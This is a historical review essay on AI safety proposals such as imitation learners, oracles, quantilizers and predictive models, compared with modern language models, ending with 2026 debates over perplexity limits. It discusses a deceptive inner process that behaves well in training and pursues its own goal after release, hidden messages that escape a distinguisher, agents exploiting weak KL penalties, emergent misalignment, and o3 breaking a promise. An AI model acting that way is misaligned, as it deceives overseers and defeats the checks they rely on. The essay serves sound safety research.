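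Several of these describe a goal-directed process inside the imitator. Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a good predictor must decide what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions might want more resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would only have seen its choices affect a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out. In the simplest model that fits this experience, its choices have no other effects. To seize more computers, it would have to believe in a more complicated connection to the outside world, for which it had no evidence.

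Yudkowsky had also pointed out in 2023 that a machine able to simulate a person making plans must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but distinguish between working out a plan and carrying it out. If part of the imitator works out which emails would get a factory built, the result is a set of numbers in memory, and no factory is built unless something sends the emails. The imitator also has to plan only as people do, which is fairly well and a bit lazily.

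Evan Hubinger and colleagues had described a more deliberate danger in 2019. A process with its own goal might predict well throughout training, so that the training program leaves it unchanged, and then pursue the goal after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that this process would need beliefs that don't help it imitate anyone, such as the belief that it runs on a computer on Earth and will still exist after the next update. They also argue that training would gradually remove the process. Another part of the network would have to work out what the person would do, and the hidden process would only approve the answer every time. They write that a rock could do that job, so training should replace the process with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this second reply isn't decisive and depends on how the network is built.

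In the remaining arguments, the imitator learns the wrong rule from its data. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this as well as possible" might be a simpler rule than "achieve this as a person would", and that a machine might learn it instead. Cohen and Hutter respond that no person has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so the data contradict the simpler rule. But Krueger was thinking of a neural network partway through training, which might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between.

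Gwern wrote a story in which a language model comes to believe it is a character in a tale about an AI that takes over, and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter note that a human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work, so a model imitating the author couldn't either. They also reject Christiano's malign-prior argument, because they think adding a scheming civilisation to an explanation of the data makes it more complicated.

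Their replies about hidden processes are strong where the training data are fixed and nothing rewards a prediction for its effects. The opening argument is more questionable. One critic pointed out that nobody has ever had the power to dominate everyone else, so the fact that nobody has done so is weak evidence of what people would do with that power. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, but mainly because it seemed unlikely to give machines that power.

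Bootstrapping weakens that reassurance. A person with several generations of AI assistants might be able to do things that no one in history could, and a machine that imitated this person would gain the same abilities. Christiano proposed bootstrapping to overcome the limits of human foresight, but it would take imitation beyond the range of behaviour on which Cohen and Hutter base their confidence. Their argument also assumes that the machine imitates people well, so it does not cover the robot with the blocks, which imitates them badly.

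### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to models that developers train further with reinforcement learning. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term and are trained "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They regard such agents as a real threat to human survival and want governments to restrict them while leaving imitators largely alone. Their conclusion might therefore cover a base model that has only learned to predict human text, but not the assistants and agents that developers make from it.

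Those systems still use part of the copycat idea. The penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its starting model is, on average, a multiple of the KL divergence from the new model to the old one. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents held close to a predictive model in this way. They show that the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the predictive model is Bayesian, meaning that it assigns probabilities to many possible accounts of the trusted person.

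A predictor's uncertainty can weaken the penalty for diverging from a person's behaviour. Suppose that a trusted person would never take a certain harmful action. An agent that took it would diverge infinitely from the person's real behaviour, as the robot that stacked blocks slowly did. But a predictor that has never seen the person in such a situation can't rule the action out, and might give it a probability of one in a thousand. The agent's divergence from the prediction is then only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the training program multiplies this by 0.02, the agent loses about 0.14 points of reward, and will take the action whenever it expects to gain more than that. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2021 would ask the person what to do when faced with the same uncertainty.

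## Imitating human answers to questions: work at MIRI in 2016

The robot in Christiano's blocks example has exact information about what its user does but still imitates him badly. At MIRI, Jessica Taylor studied a related problem that arises when the behaviour to imitate is written text.

### The question-and-answer problem

In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Taylor considered how to train a model to answer new questions as a person would, given many pairs of questions and the person's answers, each a string of characters. The demonstrations that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT had the same form.

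Taylor discussed two existing methods and found neither entirely satisfactory. In a generative adversarial model, which Christiano adapted for "meeting halfway", an imitator tries to fool a distinguisher. The distinguisher can often detect a poor imitation. For example, if people always solve a Sudoku puzzle and the imitator can't, the distinguisher only has to check the finished grid, which is much easier than solving the puzzle. Also, if there is an efficient way to imitate the person, the imitator can use it to get a good score.

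The weakness is that the imitator may differ from people in ways the distinguisher can't detect. In Taylor's example, people always produce photos of cat drawings. The imitator produces similar photos with messages hidden in them, without lowering its score.

Taylor called the other method "retrodiction". The imitator outputs a probability distribution over possible answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Hidden messages now lower the score. If half of the imitator's answers contained messages that people never include, only half of its probability would be left for the answers people do give, so its average score would fall by ln 2, or about 0.69.

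The name comes from the need to show, in hindsight, that the person's answer was likely. This is difficult for models that make hidden choices before they write anything. The probability of an answer y is then

P(y) = Σ_z P(z) × P(y | z)

where z runs over the hidden choices, such as all the possible plans for an essay. There are usually too many to add up, so a program has to work out which of them could have led to the answer. Variational autoencoders, one of Taylor's examples, train a second network to do this.

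Taylor saw no guarantee that this would be feasible in every case where imitation was feasible. For example, suppose the person answers a question by secretly choosing two very large prime numbers and multiplying them. A machine can easily do the same. But to show that the person's number was a likely answer, a program would have to recover the two primes, and no publicly known method can do this quickly for numbers that large.

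Taylor also objected that the score doesn't measure how good the model is in absolute terms. An average score of −40 might mean that the model can't solve puzzles that people always solve, or only that people word their answers in many different ways.

### Predicting the answer piece by piece

Taylor did not list the method that language models use, which is to predict an answer one piece at a time, so there is no verdict on it. It does fit Taylor's definition of retrodiction, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

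P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the person answering writes "It is Canberra". If the model gave "It" a probability of 50%, "is" 90% and "Canberra" 80%, the probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the score is ln 0.36, or about −1.02. Pretraining maximises the same quantity, calculated here for one answer.

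The calculation involves no hidden choices to reconstruct, but a high score can still be out of reach. A model that writes the digits of the product from left to right has no practical way to tell which digits will form a product of two primes. If the training text shows the primes first and then the multiplication, every step becomes easy to predict. Language models benefit from worked solutions for a similar reason.

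Taylor's complaint about absolute performance largely applies to language models too. Nobody knows how well human writing could possibly be predicted, so developers can't tell from the pretraining score alone how much a model has left to learn. They therefore use separate tests with known answers. A later commenter suggested that ordinary supervised learning would solve Taylor's problem and also placed it under retrodiction, but admitted to not knowing the details of how to do it.

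### Robust human imitation in the 2016 agenda

The problem also appeared in a research plan for AI systems built with machine learning. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described eight research areas:

1. recognising cases that the training data leave ambiguous
2. robust human imitation
3. helping an overseer judge a system's actions
4. goals about the world rather than about sensor readings
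5. concepts that exclude strange borderline cases
6. limiting side effects
7. mild optimisation, or not trying too hard
8. removing incentives to deceive people or compete for resources

In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk that MIRI published in February 2017, Taylor explained the assumptions that advanced AI would probably rely on something like deep learning, that it might arrive within a couple of decades, and that it would be a good idea to build systems that carry out particular large tasks, such as curing cancer. Taylor wasn't confident that all of this was true. The method was to imagine existing systems getting better and better scores on existing tasks, and to ask what would go wrong.

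Imitation extends the first research area, in which a system that recognises ambiguous cases can stop and ask a person. Taylor and colleagues considered a system whose whole objective is to do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. They argued that if the system succeeded, the outcome would be no worse than if that person had the system's abilities. But the objective needs a careful definition, because a system could try to find out what the person would have done by performing brain surgery on them. They wanted a measurable objective on which better imitation always earns a better score.

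They formalised the problem much as Taylor had, using a large corpus of questions that one particular human had already answered. It would be hard to make such a corpus large enough. Someone who wrote fifty 200-word answers every day for ten years would produce about 36 million words, while Dolma's three trillion tokens are tens of thousands of times as much. Developers of language models avoided this shortage by pooling the writing of millions of people instead of imitating one trusted person.

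Taylor and colleagues again discussed adversarial models and variational autoencoders as possible methods. They pointed out that if the distinguisher in an adversarial model can judge grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers. Variational autoencoders could efficiently imitate only "reversible" procedures, those that a program can trace backwards from the result. The researchers asked which tasks are reversible, and whether extra information could make others so. For example, a procedure that multiplies two primes becomes reversible if it writes down the primes before their product.

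Taylor and colleagues cited programs that caption images one word at a time, but only to show that neural networks can learn human concepts. They also cited inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what reward a person is pursuing and then pursues it. Programs using this method had flown helicopters as skillfully as human pilots. Taylor and colleagues doubted that the method would scale safely because it treats people as pursuing a reward, when they are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral".

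Taylor and colleagues' largest doubt was whether imitation could work for a task like designing a new kind of jet engine. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. Pretraining has shown that imitation can produce considerable skill in technical subjects. For the hardest tasks, however, developers also reward models directly for correct results, which is closer to teaching them engineering. No current language model has the statistical guarantee that Taylor and colleagues wanted, that a system would eventually give good answers reliably.

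The third area dealt with approval-directed agents, whose overseer must be able to judge what they do. A machine that writes novels might plagiarize without being caught, even by a more intelligent overseer, because copying a book is easier than finding out which book someone copied. One possible solution, based on a suggestion of Christiano's, was that the machine could submit a report with each novel listing the works it drew on. The researchers didn't know what form a report should take if it also had to reveal kinds of cheating that nobody had thought of.

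### Quantilizers

A maximiser can do much better than an imitator, but it may choose an action that no sensible person would take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced a paper by Taylor, gives the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor proposed a compromise called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which could be a human imitator's probability of taking each action. It ranks the actions by how well they are expected to achieve the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

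The random choice limits how much harm the search can add. If the base distribution gives action a the probability γ(a), the quantilizer gives it γ(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and 0 if it isn't. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) be the cost of an action, which is never negative. Then

expected cost = Σₐ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ γ(a) × c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. The sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times as high.

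Suppose q = 0.01 and a human trader would choose a plan that crashes the market once in a million times. In the worst case, the crash plans are also the most profitable, so all of them are in the top 1%. They then make up one in 10,000 of the plans the quantilizer chooses from, whereas a maximiser would choose one every time. The designers don't have to know that crashes are the danger, because the bound holds for any cost that is rare under the base distribution. Taylor and colleagues note that if the unknown cost is the worst possible one that is still low for an average action, quantilizing is the best way to balance reward against cost.

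A common technique with language models has the same property. A program samples, say, 100 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so it can't become more than 100 times as likely as it is in a single sample.

This is stricter than a limit on the KL divergence, the measure used in InstructGPT's penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. A system limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could take an action that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution about 38% of the time.

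The main problem, according to Taylor and colleagues, is finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% will probably solve the task. The limit on harm also limits success. If a person would stumble on a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten million. One critic called the idea a failure because a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits, here about 6.6, for choosing its strategy. Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle had a similar limit, and the critic thought MIRI's researchers had already found such restrictions unsatisfactory.

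If a learned imitator gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to something the person would never do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it up to 10% of the time. The same uncertainty in the imitator also weakens the KL penalty. In a long task, if the system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately, a particular sequence of actions could become 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as likely, so the bound gives almost no protection against harm that requires the whole sequence.

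### The dispute over predicting a planner

Also in 2016, Taylor discussed kinds of goals for AI with Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and published notes on the conversation. Taylor doubted that anyone could safely point to a concept, such as "paperclip", inside an AI's model of the world and tell the AI to pursue it. Soares answered that people learn concepts from a few examples, and that machines might learn the same natural categories.

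Taylor preferred goals based on short-term predictions of people because developers can test them. Suppose one predictor always gives a probability of 90% to what a person actually does, and another always gives 50%. After 20 observations, the evidence favours the first by 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000 to one. Nobody can test a machine's concept of a paperclip this way. Soares agreed that this was an advantage, and that predictions of humans would probably be the best basis for the goals of the first powerful AI systems.

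Soares nevertheless objected that, because people make plans, a machine that predicts them well must do some planning itself. He thought researchers would therefore probably have to understand planning before they could build the predictor. Another researcher replied that people expect to build predictors for all sorts of systems without first understanding each one, and asked why planners should be different.

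Taylor tried to reconstruct the argument, without being fully convinced by it. Physically simulating a human brain would take far too much computing power, so there must be some other reason to expect the predictor to work. Perhaps it infers what the person is trying to achieve and then plans towards the same goal itself. In that case, its predictions are only as good as its planning, and people who don't understand its planning have little reason to trust it. The other researcher replied that a learned, approximate model of a person could be enough, just as a machine can predict the weather without a built-in faculty for doing so.

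Taylor thought that pattern recognition might be enough to predict what someone will say after a minute's thought, but that to predict what they will conclude after two weeks, a machine has to decide which thoughts are worth having, as the person does. A very accurate predictor would be safe, but a partly accurate one might be excellent at planning and mediocre at working out what the person wants. Such a predictor could predict well during training and later produce a skilful plan for the wrong goal.

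Christiano accepted most of the argument about prediction. He wrote that predicting an intelligent agent is hard in the same way as building one, so a proposal that "just" requires a good predictor hasn't avoided the danger. If engineers didn't build planning in, he thought, training would probably produce it anyway, in a form they understood even less. But he disagreed about what researchers should do next. He argued that an act-based agent that starts with mistaken ideas about how to make decisions can still defer to people, who can correct it, and that Yudkowsky had not properly considered systems in which reinforcement learning teaches a machine how to think. Christiano wanted to solve the problems of existing techniques first, partly because those solutions would matter most if advanced AI arrived soon.

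Language models count against Soares's claim that researchers would need to understand planning first. Developers had no theory of planning and built in no mechanism for it, yet they trained networks that can continue a person's plan. Taylor's more cautious worry, that people can't be sure a predictor is safe unless they understand how it plans, still applies because developers understand only part of what happens inside these networks.

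Christiano's expectation about reinforcement learning was especially accurate. Companies now use reinforcement learning to teach models which steps to write next on long problems. But a model trained this way no longer just predicts people, so accurate prediction can't make it safe. The late version of o3 that broke its promise resembled the planner Taylor had feared, though it went wrong because of what training rewarded, not because it misjudged what a person wanted.

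The dispute continued in the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses its actions for their results. One participant objected that the post's examples all began with an agent trapped in a box, while real predictors come from fitting a model to past observations. Another answered that the best-fitting model would probably be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. The ability to plan helps a predictor, but doesn't imply that the predictor has a goal of its own.

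### The agenda after 2016

In August 2016 MIRI planned to begin work on the machine-learning agenda alongside its older research on the theory of ideal agents, according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). By April 2017 its senior staff had concluded that advanced AI was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought. This might have been a reason to work harder on the new agenda. A participant in the discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* had explained that the agenda was meant for a fairly pessimistic scenario, with little time left and AI systems no more principled than deep learning.

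MIRI reduced its work on the agenda in 2017. Its *2017 in review* (2018) still called the agenda's problems highly important but said MIRI had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced plans to hire software engineers and try out new ideas in code, while work on the theory of agents continued.

One concern from the conversation with Soares became more prominent in 2017, when MIRI began to study "subsystem alignment", the problem of making sure that the parts of an AI system don't pursue goals of their own. MIRI credited earlier writing by Yudkowsky, by Christiano on the universal prior, and by Taylor on the difficulty of making predictors harmless.

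## How the seven proposals compare with real language models

A current language model gets a broad yes on all five comparison questions. The answers for the seven proposals are more mixed.

| Proposal | Ability from predicting recorded data? | Human text or behaviour as data? | One model for many tasks? | Human judgement in training? | Acts on the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's definitions, 2011–2012 | No, prediction only defines the goal | Yes, one person's record | Yes | No, the judgement is imaginary | Yes |
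| Oracle AI, 2012 | No | Only as a library | Yes | Partly, as feedback on test answers | No |
| Tool AI, 2012 | Partly, using an algorithm copied from human thinking | Not specified | Yes | Not specified | No |
| Approval-directed agent, 2014 | Not specified | Partly, a person's ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, from 2015 | Partly, it learns from later events | No | Yes | Only in Christiano's version | No |
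| Imitation learners and other act-based agents, 2015–2016 | Yes, for imitation learners | Yes, demonstrations | Partly, often one task at a time | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's imitation of answers, 2016 | Yes | Yes, one person's answers | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |

The column on many tasks makes the proposals look better than they should, because most of them get a yes only because their authors assumed a generally intelligent machine and then asked how to use it safely. The proposals did better on supervision. Armstrong and colleagues suggested training an oracle on people's reactions to its answers, and Christiano worked out how a machine could follow predicted ratings. Tallinn, who was criticising tool AI, described something very like a harness.

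The proposals were weakest at anticipating where a language model's abilities come from. Even the two that involve learning from human behaviour used imitation mainly to make a capable machine behave acceptably. Taylor and colleagues came closest to suggesting the right data, but they wanted to collect it from one trusted person, and they doubted that imitation would be a good way to learn engineering.

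The best counter-evidence is *Prosaic AI alignment*, an essay Christiano published in November 2016. It considers the possibility that people will build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Christiano thought a large neural network might reproduce fast human thinking, and that simple additions such as memory and attention might supply much of what else was needed. Some variant of reinforcement learning, perhaps combined with imitation, could then train the whole system. He wanted safety researchers to prepare for this because nobody knew how to make such a system safe, and they might not learn how by building it.

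Christiano's proposal describes the route developers took well, but it has an important gap because it does not identify predicting ordinary text as the step that would supply general knowledge. He expected much of the models' ability to come from reinforcement learning. In practice, developers got broadly capable models from prediction first and added most of the reinforcement learning later.

None of the seven proposals connected text prediction with general intelligence, although a version of that idea was already available outside AI safety when they were written. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, whose ideal agent AIXI Karnofsky and Yudkowsky later argued about, launched a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. He reasoned that a program needs to understand text to compress it well. The prize linked text prediction to general intelligence, though it didn't involve training a huge network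 on much of the web.

### Predicting the world, a judgement or an action

The proposals also differ in what the machine predicts. Tool AI and the counterfactual oracle predict events, as Oracle AI does when someone asks it for a forecast. An approval-directed agent predicts a person's judgement, as would the AI in Christiano's 2012 definition. Imitation learners predict what a person would do or write.

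A language model can do all of these in response to a single prompt:

> Notes on the Lind orchard, 14 April. The forecast is −3 °C tonight and the apple trees are in blossom. Marta Lind can run the sprinklers until dawn, which protects the blossom with a layer of ice, or leave them off. Complete each line.
>
> If the sprinklers stay off, the share of blossom lost by morning will be …
>
> If Marta thought about it for an hour, her mark out of ten for running them would be …
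>
> What Marta will actually do tonight is …

Suppose the model outputs "40%", "9" and "go to bed, because the pump wakes the neighbours". Karnofsky's tool would show Marta the 40% and leave the decision to her. An approval-directed agent would use the 9 and turn the sprinklers on, while an imitation learner would follow the third output and leave them off.

The forecast can be better than any Marta could make, and she can check it in the morning if the sprinklers stay off. But it doesn't show how much blossom is worth a night's sleep. Marta can take that into account when she marks a plan, as far as she understands the situation. But if a program searched thousands of plans for the one she would mark highest, it might find one that only sounds good to her. A program that predicts her action doesn't do this search, but it reproduces her habits, including any she would like to change.

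A base model treats all three lines as text to continue. Pretraining scores it on how well it predicts what people wrote about orchards, whether or not it was accurate. If growers tend to exaggerate frost damage in their notes, the best prediction for the first line is also an exaggeration. An assistant later trained on human feedback would probably treat the prompt as a request for help. It might answer all three questions carefully and suggest that Marta warn the neighbours. Neither Marta nor any other particular person would have written that reply, so it is unclear whom the model is predicting.

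### Simulators, cameras and characters

In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus published *Simulators* on LessWrong. The essay compared GPT-3 with the older categories, including agent, oracle, tool and imitator, and argued that each was misleading. GPT-3 could depict an agent pursuing a goal or an expert answering a question without being either. Janus called the model a simulator, and the characters and situations in its text simulacra. A simulator relates to its simulacra as the laws of physics relate to the objects that obey them. When a model continues Marta's notes, the Marta in the text has a stake in the apples but the model does not.

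Janus concluded from this that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, up to the limit of its ability. On this view, Shane and Yudkowsky could both have been right in their 2008 dispute about oracles.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, which builds on janus's account, contrasts likely outcomes with optimal ones. A predictive model asked for a lot of paperclips describes somebody buying them in a shop, because that is how people usually get them. A machine that maximised the number of paperclips would look for something far more drastic. The essay also discusses keeping the model similar to a counterfactual oracle by scoring it only on existing text. But developers would then have to give up human feedback, and the model might be poor at predicting a future in which everybody uses it.

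In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues accept much of this but describe the model as predicting what a kind of camera would show of the whole world. The camera is the process that turns events into training data, which includes someone writing a web page and a program collecting and filtering it. They find it implausible that a powerful model simulates only one author at a time, and expect it to represent the author's immediate surroundings in detail and more distant things roughly.

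On this account, a prompt is evidence from which the model infers the rest of the situation. The inference can go wrong in ways the user doesn't notice. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that has little information about Hubinger and is given text saying that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. It might infer that he went home to his family, when he actually grew up in the Bay Area. A prompt also establishes only that certain text exists, not that the text is true. The words "New York Times" at the top of a page don't guarantee that the newspaper published it.

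The most serious version of the problem involves text written by other AI systems. A user who wants advanced research might prompt the model with the opening of a brilliant paper from the future. If the model infers that an AI probably wrote the paper, it will predict what that AI would write, and that AI might be hostile. The user would think they were consulting a human expert. Hubinger and colleagues therefore regard prompting as a safety problem, but they still consider careful prompting the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work from a model.

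Yudkowsky raised a different objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), arguing that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, some web pages list a cryptographic hash followed by the data it came from. The writer only had to run a simple program, but a perfect predictor would have to reverse the hash. Similarly, a scientist copies a measurement into a paper, but the predictor has to work out what the measurement was. Yudkowsky was responding to the common argument that a model trained on human text would end up about as intelligent as the humans who wrote it. He concluded that human ability is not the upper limit for this task, and that a system trained on it probably wouldn't think as people do.

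Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted the first conclusion but disputed the second. He noted that human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report, and that there is no limit to how good they could get at this either. If such a task led to alien thinking, people should think in an alien way too. So the difficulty of a task doesn't determine how a system trained on it will think.

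Kulveit's reply seems right, and Yudkowsky's argument has a further limit. A model can be better at prediction than any person without producing better text. If a text appears to be by a careless author, the most accurate continuation is also careless. The model's extra ability then doesn't show in its output until developers find a prompt or training method that elicits it.

Research since 2025 has concentrated on the character that later training draws out. In *Emergent Misalignment*, from February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples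 asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

The answers in the two versions were identical, so the difference had to come from what the requests implied about whoever was answering. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users is a different character from one that helps a teacher. This fits janus's account well, because the model seems to have learned what kind of character would write such code as well as how to write it.

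*The Persona Selection Model*, published by researchers at Anthropic in February 2026, proposes that pretraining teaches a network to portray many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It leaves open whether the network might also have aims that do not belong to the character.

Almost nothing in the seven proposals corresponds to such a character. Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's essays, was meant to be a particular human being, and an imitation learner could be compared with its user. The Assistant isn't a copy of a real person, so there is no one to compare it with. Developers describe how they want it to behave, and the model fills in the rest from its training text, which includes stories about AI. The nearest precedent is Christiano's remark in 2014 that programmers who wanted a wiser overseer could describe one in the question.

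Characters may not explain everything that later training does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Such a trait could spread because it earns more reward, whatever character the model started with.

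### How far "predictor" still describes current systems

Training on human feedback leaves more of the original predictor in place than one might expect. If developers penalise the model for departing from its starting point, as they did with InstructGPT, the best possible result is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the starting model's probability for response x, r(x) is its predicted score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is 99 times as likely to give a frank reply as a flattering one. If the flattering reply scores 4.6β higher, the two become about equally likely, since exp(4.6) is roughly 99. If it scores 9.2β higher, flattery becomes about 100 times as likely as frankness. The trained model is a reweighted predictor, and a response that the starting model would never give still has a probability of zero.

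For this reason *Conditioning Predictive Models* counts such training as one way of conditioning a predictor, though Hubinger and colleagues were unsure that this was the best way to understand it. Whether the model's output still resembles a prediction depends on what developers reward. One writer imagines a model that learns to write books. If developers reward a cheerful tone, they should get something like the cheerful books that people write. If they reward books that persuade their readers, the model may learn to argue every time that the sky is blue, because readers always end up agreeing. Its books would then no longer resemble a prediction of real persuasive books, which cover all sorts of subjects.

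Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks goes further in this direction, and by 2025 it had become central to progress. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining. OpenAI scaled it up by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. After that, developers concentrated on reinforcement learning. The essay found very little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4, which was a fair description until 2026.

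In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that prediction still mattered most. According to Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the many methods that developers use are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for progress. It is calculated from the average pretraining penalty per token:

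perplexity = exp(average of −ln P(true token))

A model that always gave the true token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each increase.

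OpenAI also published figures measured on code it had kept out of training. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability assigned to the true token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times as fast after that.

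Language models have kept improving while their prediction scores stayed nearly flat, which suggests that better prediction doesn't explain all of their progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to models that reason at length. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

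Pachocki's word "harnessing" can partly fit this, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to build on. If a model gets every answer to a problem wrong, all of them score −1, and comparing them teaches it nothing. A better predictor gets more problems right at least occasionally, so it can learn from more of them at this stage. But o3 could do a great deal that GPT-4o could not, so the difference is large even if it is called "harnessing".

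Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the difference. The study used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their capability scores to their base models' loss and their release dates. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in prediction.

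The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35% to 75%, and the estimate counts anything else that improved over time as an effect of later training. Ivanov was also unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' private models, particularly if a limit on perplexity pushed the companies to work harder on everything else. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that OpenAI's use of code to measure loss would favour recent models, which developers train more heavily on code. Ivanov got much the same result with ordinary web text, which eases that doubt about OpenAI's figures.

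Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Kaplan argued that a limit based on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and that developers could easily get around it.

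Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would give some of the actual tokens a probability of zero. They expect auditors to catch anything so obvious, but worry about subtler tricks and about companies switching to a different training objective. They also think existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support limiting perplexity as one part of a wider set of limits.

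Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on prediction would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, the part of training that makes a model least like a predictor and that has its own alignment problems.

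## Why the proposals stayed marginal

Some of the seven proposals resembled language models more closely than the agent with a utility function did, but few researchers worked on them, even though the ideas were known. Yudkowsky was answering people who suggested oracles as early as 2008, but the research agendas, grants and surveys of the following decade mostly dealt with other topics.

### Attention and money

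Between 2014 and 2016, three research agendas set out what people working on AI safety should study. MIRI's technical agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, has six topics, four of them about how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. None of the six is about oracles or imitation. The agenda cites the 2012 oracle paper once, on how to build a machine that has little impact on the world. It has one citation to Christiano's work on defining a person's considered judgement, and more to his research on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

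The second agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came from six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It covers five problems: side effects, exploiting flaws in a reward, oversight when human attention is scarce, safe exploration, and unfamiliar data. None is about oracles or imitation. Only Taylor and colleagues, in MIRI's machine-learning agenda, gave the proposals topics of their own. Those two topics, human imitation and the oversight of approval-directed agents, were among 19 across the three agendas.

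The money was divided in a similar way. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity Tallinn had co-founded, began what it called the first peer-reviewed grants programme for AI safety. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million for 37 researchers, an average of about $176,000. Christiano received $50,000, less than 1% of the total, to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done, according to the institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $69,000 for a meeting on AI and the future of work, and $1.5 million for a strategic research centre under Bostrom.

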